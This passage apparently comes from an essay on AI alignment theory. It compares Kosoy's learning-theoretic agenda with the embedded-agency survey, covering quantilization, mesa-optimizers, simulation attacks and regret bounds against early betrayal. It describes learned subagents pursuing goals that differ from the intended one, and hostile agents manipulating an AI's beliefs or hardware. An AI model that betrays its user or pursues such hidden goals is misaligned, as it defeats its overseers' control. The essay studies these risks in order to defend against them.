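The agenda has a closer link to the problem of imperfect goals raised in the survey. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong measure tends to find the actions for which the measure is most wrong, which is a form of Goodhart's law. *Quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits the damage. Someone supplies a distribution of ordinary actions for which the average error is at most c, and the agent picks at random from the fraction f that the measure ranks highest. On average, the agent then overestimates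 the value of its action by at most c/f. For example, if c is 0.01 and f is 0.1, the bound is 0.1. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the error falls on the actions that look best. Kosoy states that quantilization is a special case of infra-Bayesianism, but this doesn't show how to find a trustworthy distribution.

### Harmful subagents as hypotheses

An agent can create conflicts when it deliberately splits a task into parts. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who needs stairs, and who shouldn't create a helper that cares only about stairs. They worry more about conflicts that arise by accident, when a search for programs that perform well finds a *mesa-optimizer*, a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal may have matched the intended one only during training.

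*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as a problem about beliefs. A learning algorithm chooses among hypotheses, some of which describe a world controlled by a hostile agent. If the AI's prior differs too much from the user's, the AI may accept a hypothesis that the user would never have endorsed, and act as the hostile agent intends. Paul Christiano's example is the simulation attack described earlier, in which a distant agent simulates the AI's surroundings to influence it.

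An AI with an advisor has some protection. Suppose it can't tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation, and the two hypotheses predict different behaviour from the advisor at some critical moment. The AI then delegates, sees the advisor do what a person on Earth would do, and drops the simulation hypothesis. But this fails if the AI starts out almost certain that it is in the simulation. The algorithm in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* discards improbable hypotheses, so it could discard the Earth hypothesis before the critical moment. Its theorem assumes that all hypotheses start with equal weight, so it doesn't cover this case.

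Kosoy's other protection relies on physicalism. She conjectures, informally and without proof, that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs. To simulate the surroundings of an AI that watches its user closely, the attacker has to simulate the user too. A physicalist user should then take the simulation as seriously as the AI does, and the AI's beliefs would be no worse than the user's by the user's own standards. She acknowledges that a crude simulation of the user might fool the AI.

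A hostile program could also attack the AI while the AI is running it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the hardware. A metacognitive agent would be especially vulnerable if it were certain that running programs has no side effects. Kosoy has suggested slightly randomizing the code the agent runs, or running the whole AI in encrypted form so that nothing inside can usefully tamper with the computer. The encryption would slow the AI down enormously.

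Treating subagents as hypotheses works well for an algorithm that weighs explicit hypotheses and has a regret bound. The bound covers the whole system's behaviour, including at the worst moment for a betrayal. If the best policy earns 1 and an early betrayal would reduce this to 0, a regret of at most 0.01 means the probability of an early betrayal is at most 1%. Ordinary tests of average performance don't give this assurance.

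The survey discusses systems that people find by search because they don't know how to write them. Such a system may have no explicit prior, and a goal-directed process inside it needn't correspond to any hypothesis about the world. The agenda also has little on how the parts of an agent can have narrower goals without working against the whole. Its closest work on this is a modelling language with separate levels for slow and fast processes, which Kosoy says offers a natural way to formalize instrumental values.

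These omissions would matter less if engineers could write down an efficient algorithm that provably meets the regret bound. But Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already approximates the kind of prior her theory needs. A developer who relied on deep learning for this would again be choosing a network by search, and would have to show that it behaves like the learner in the theorem.
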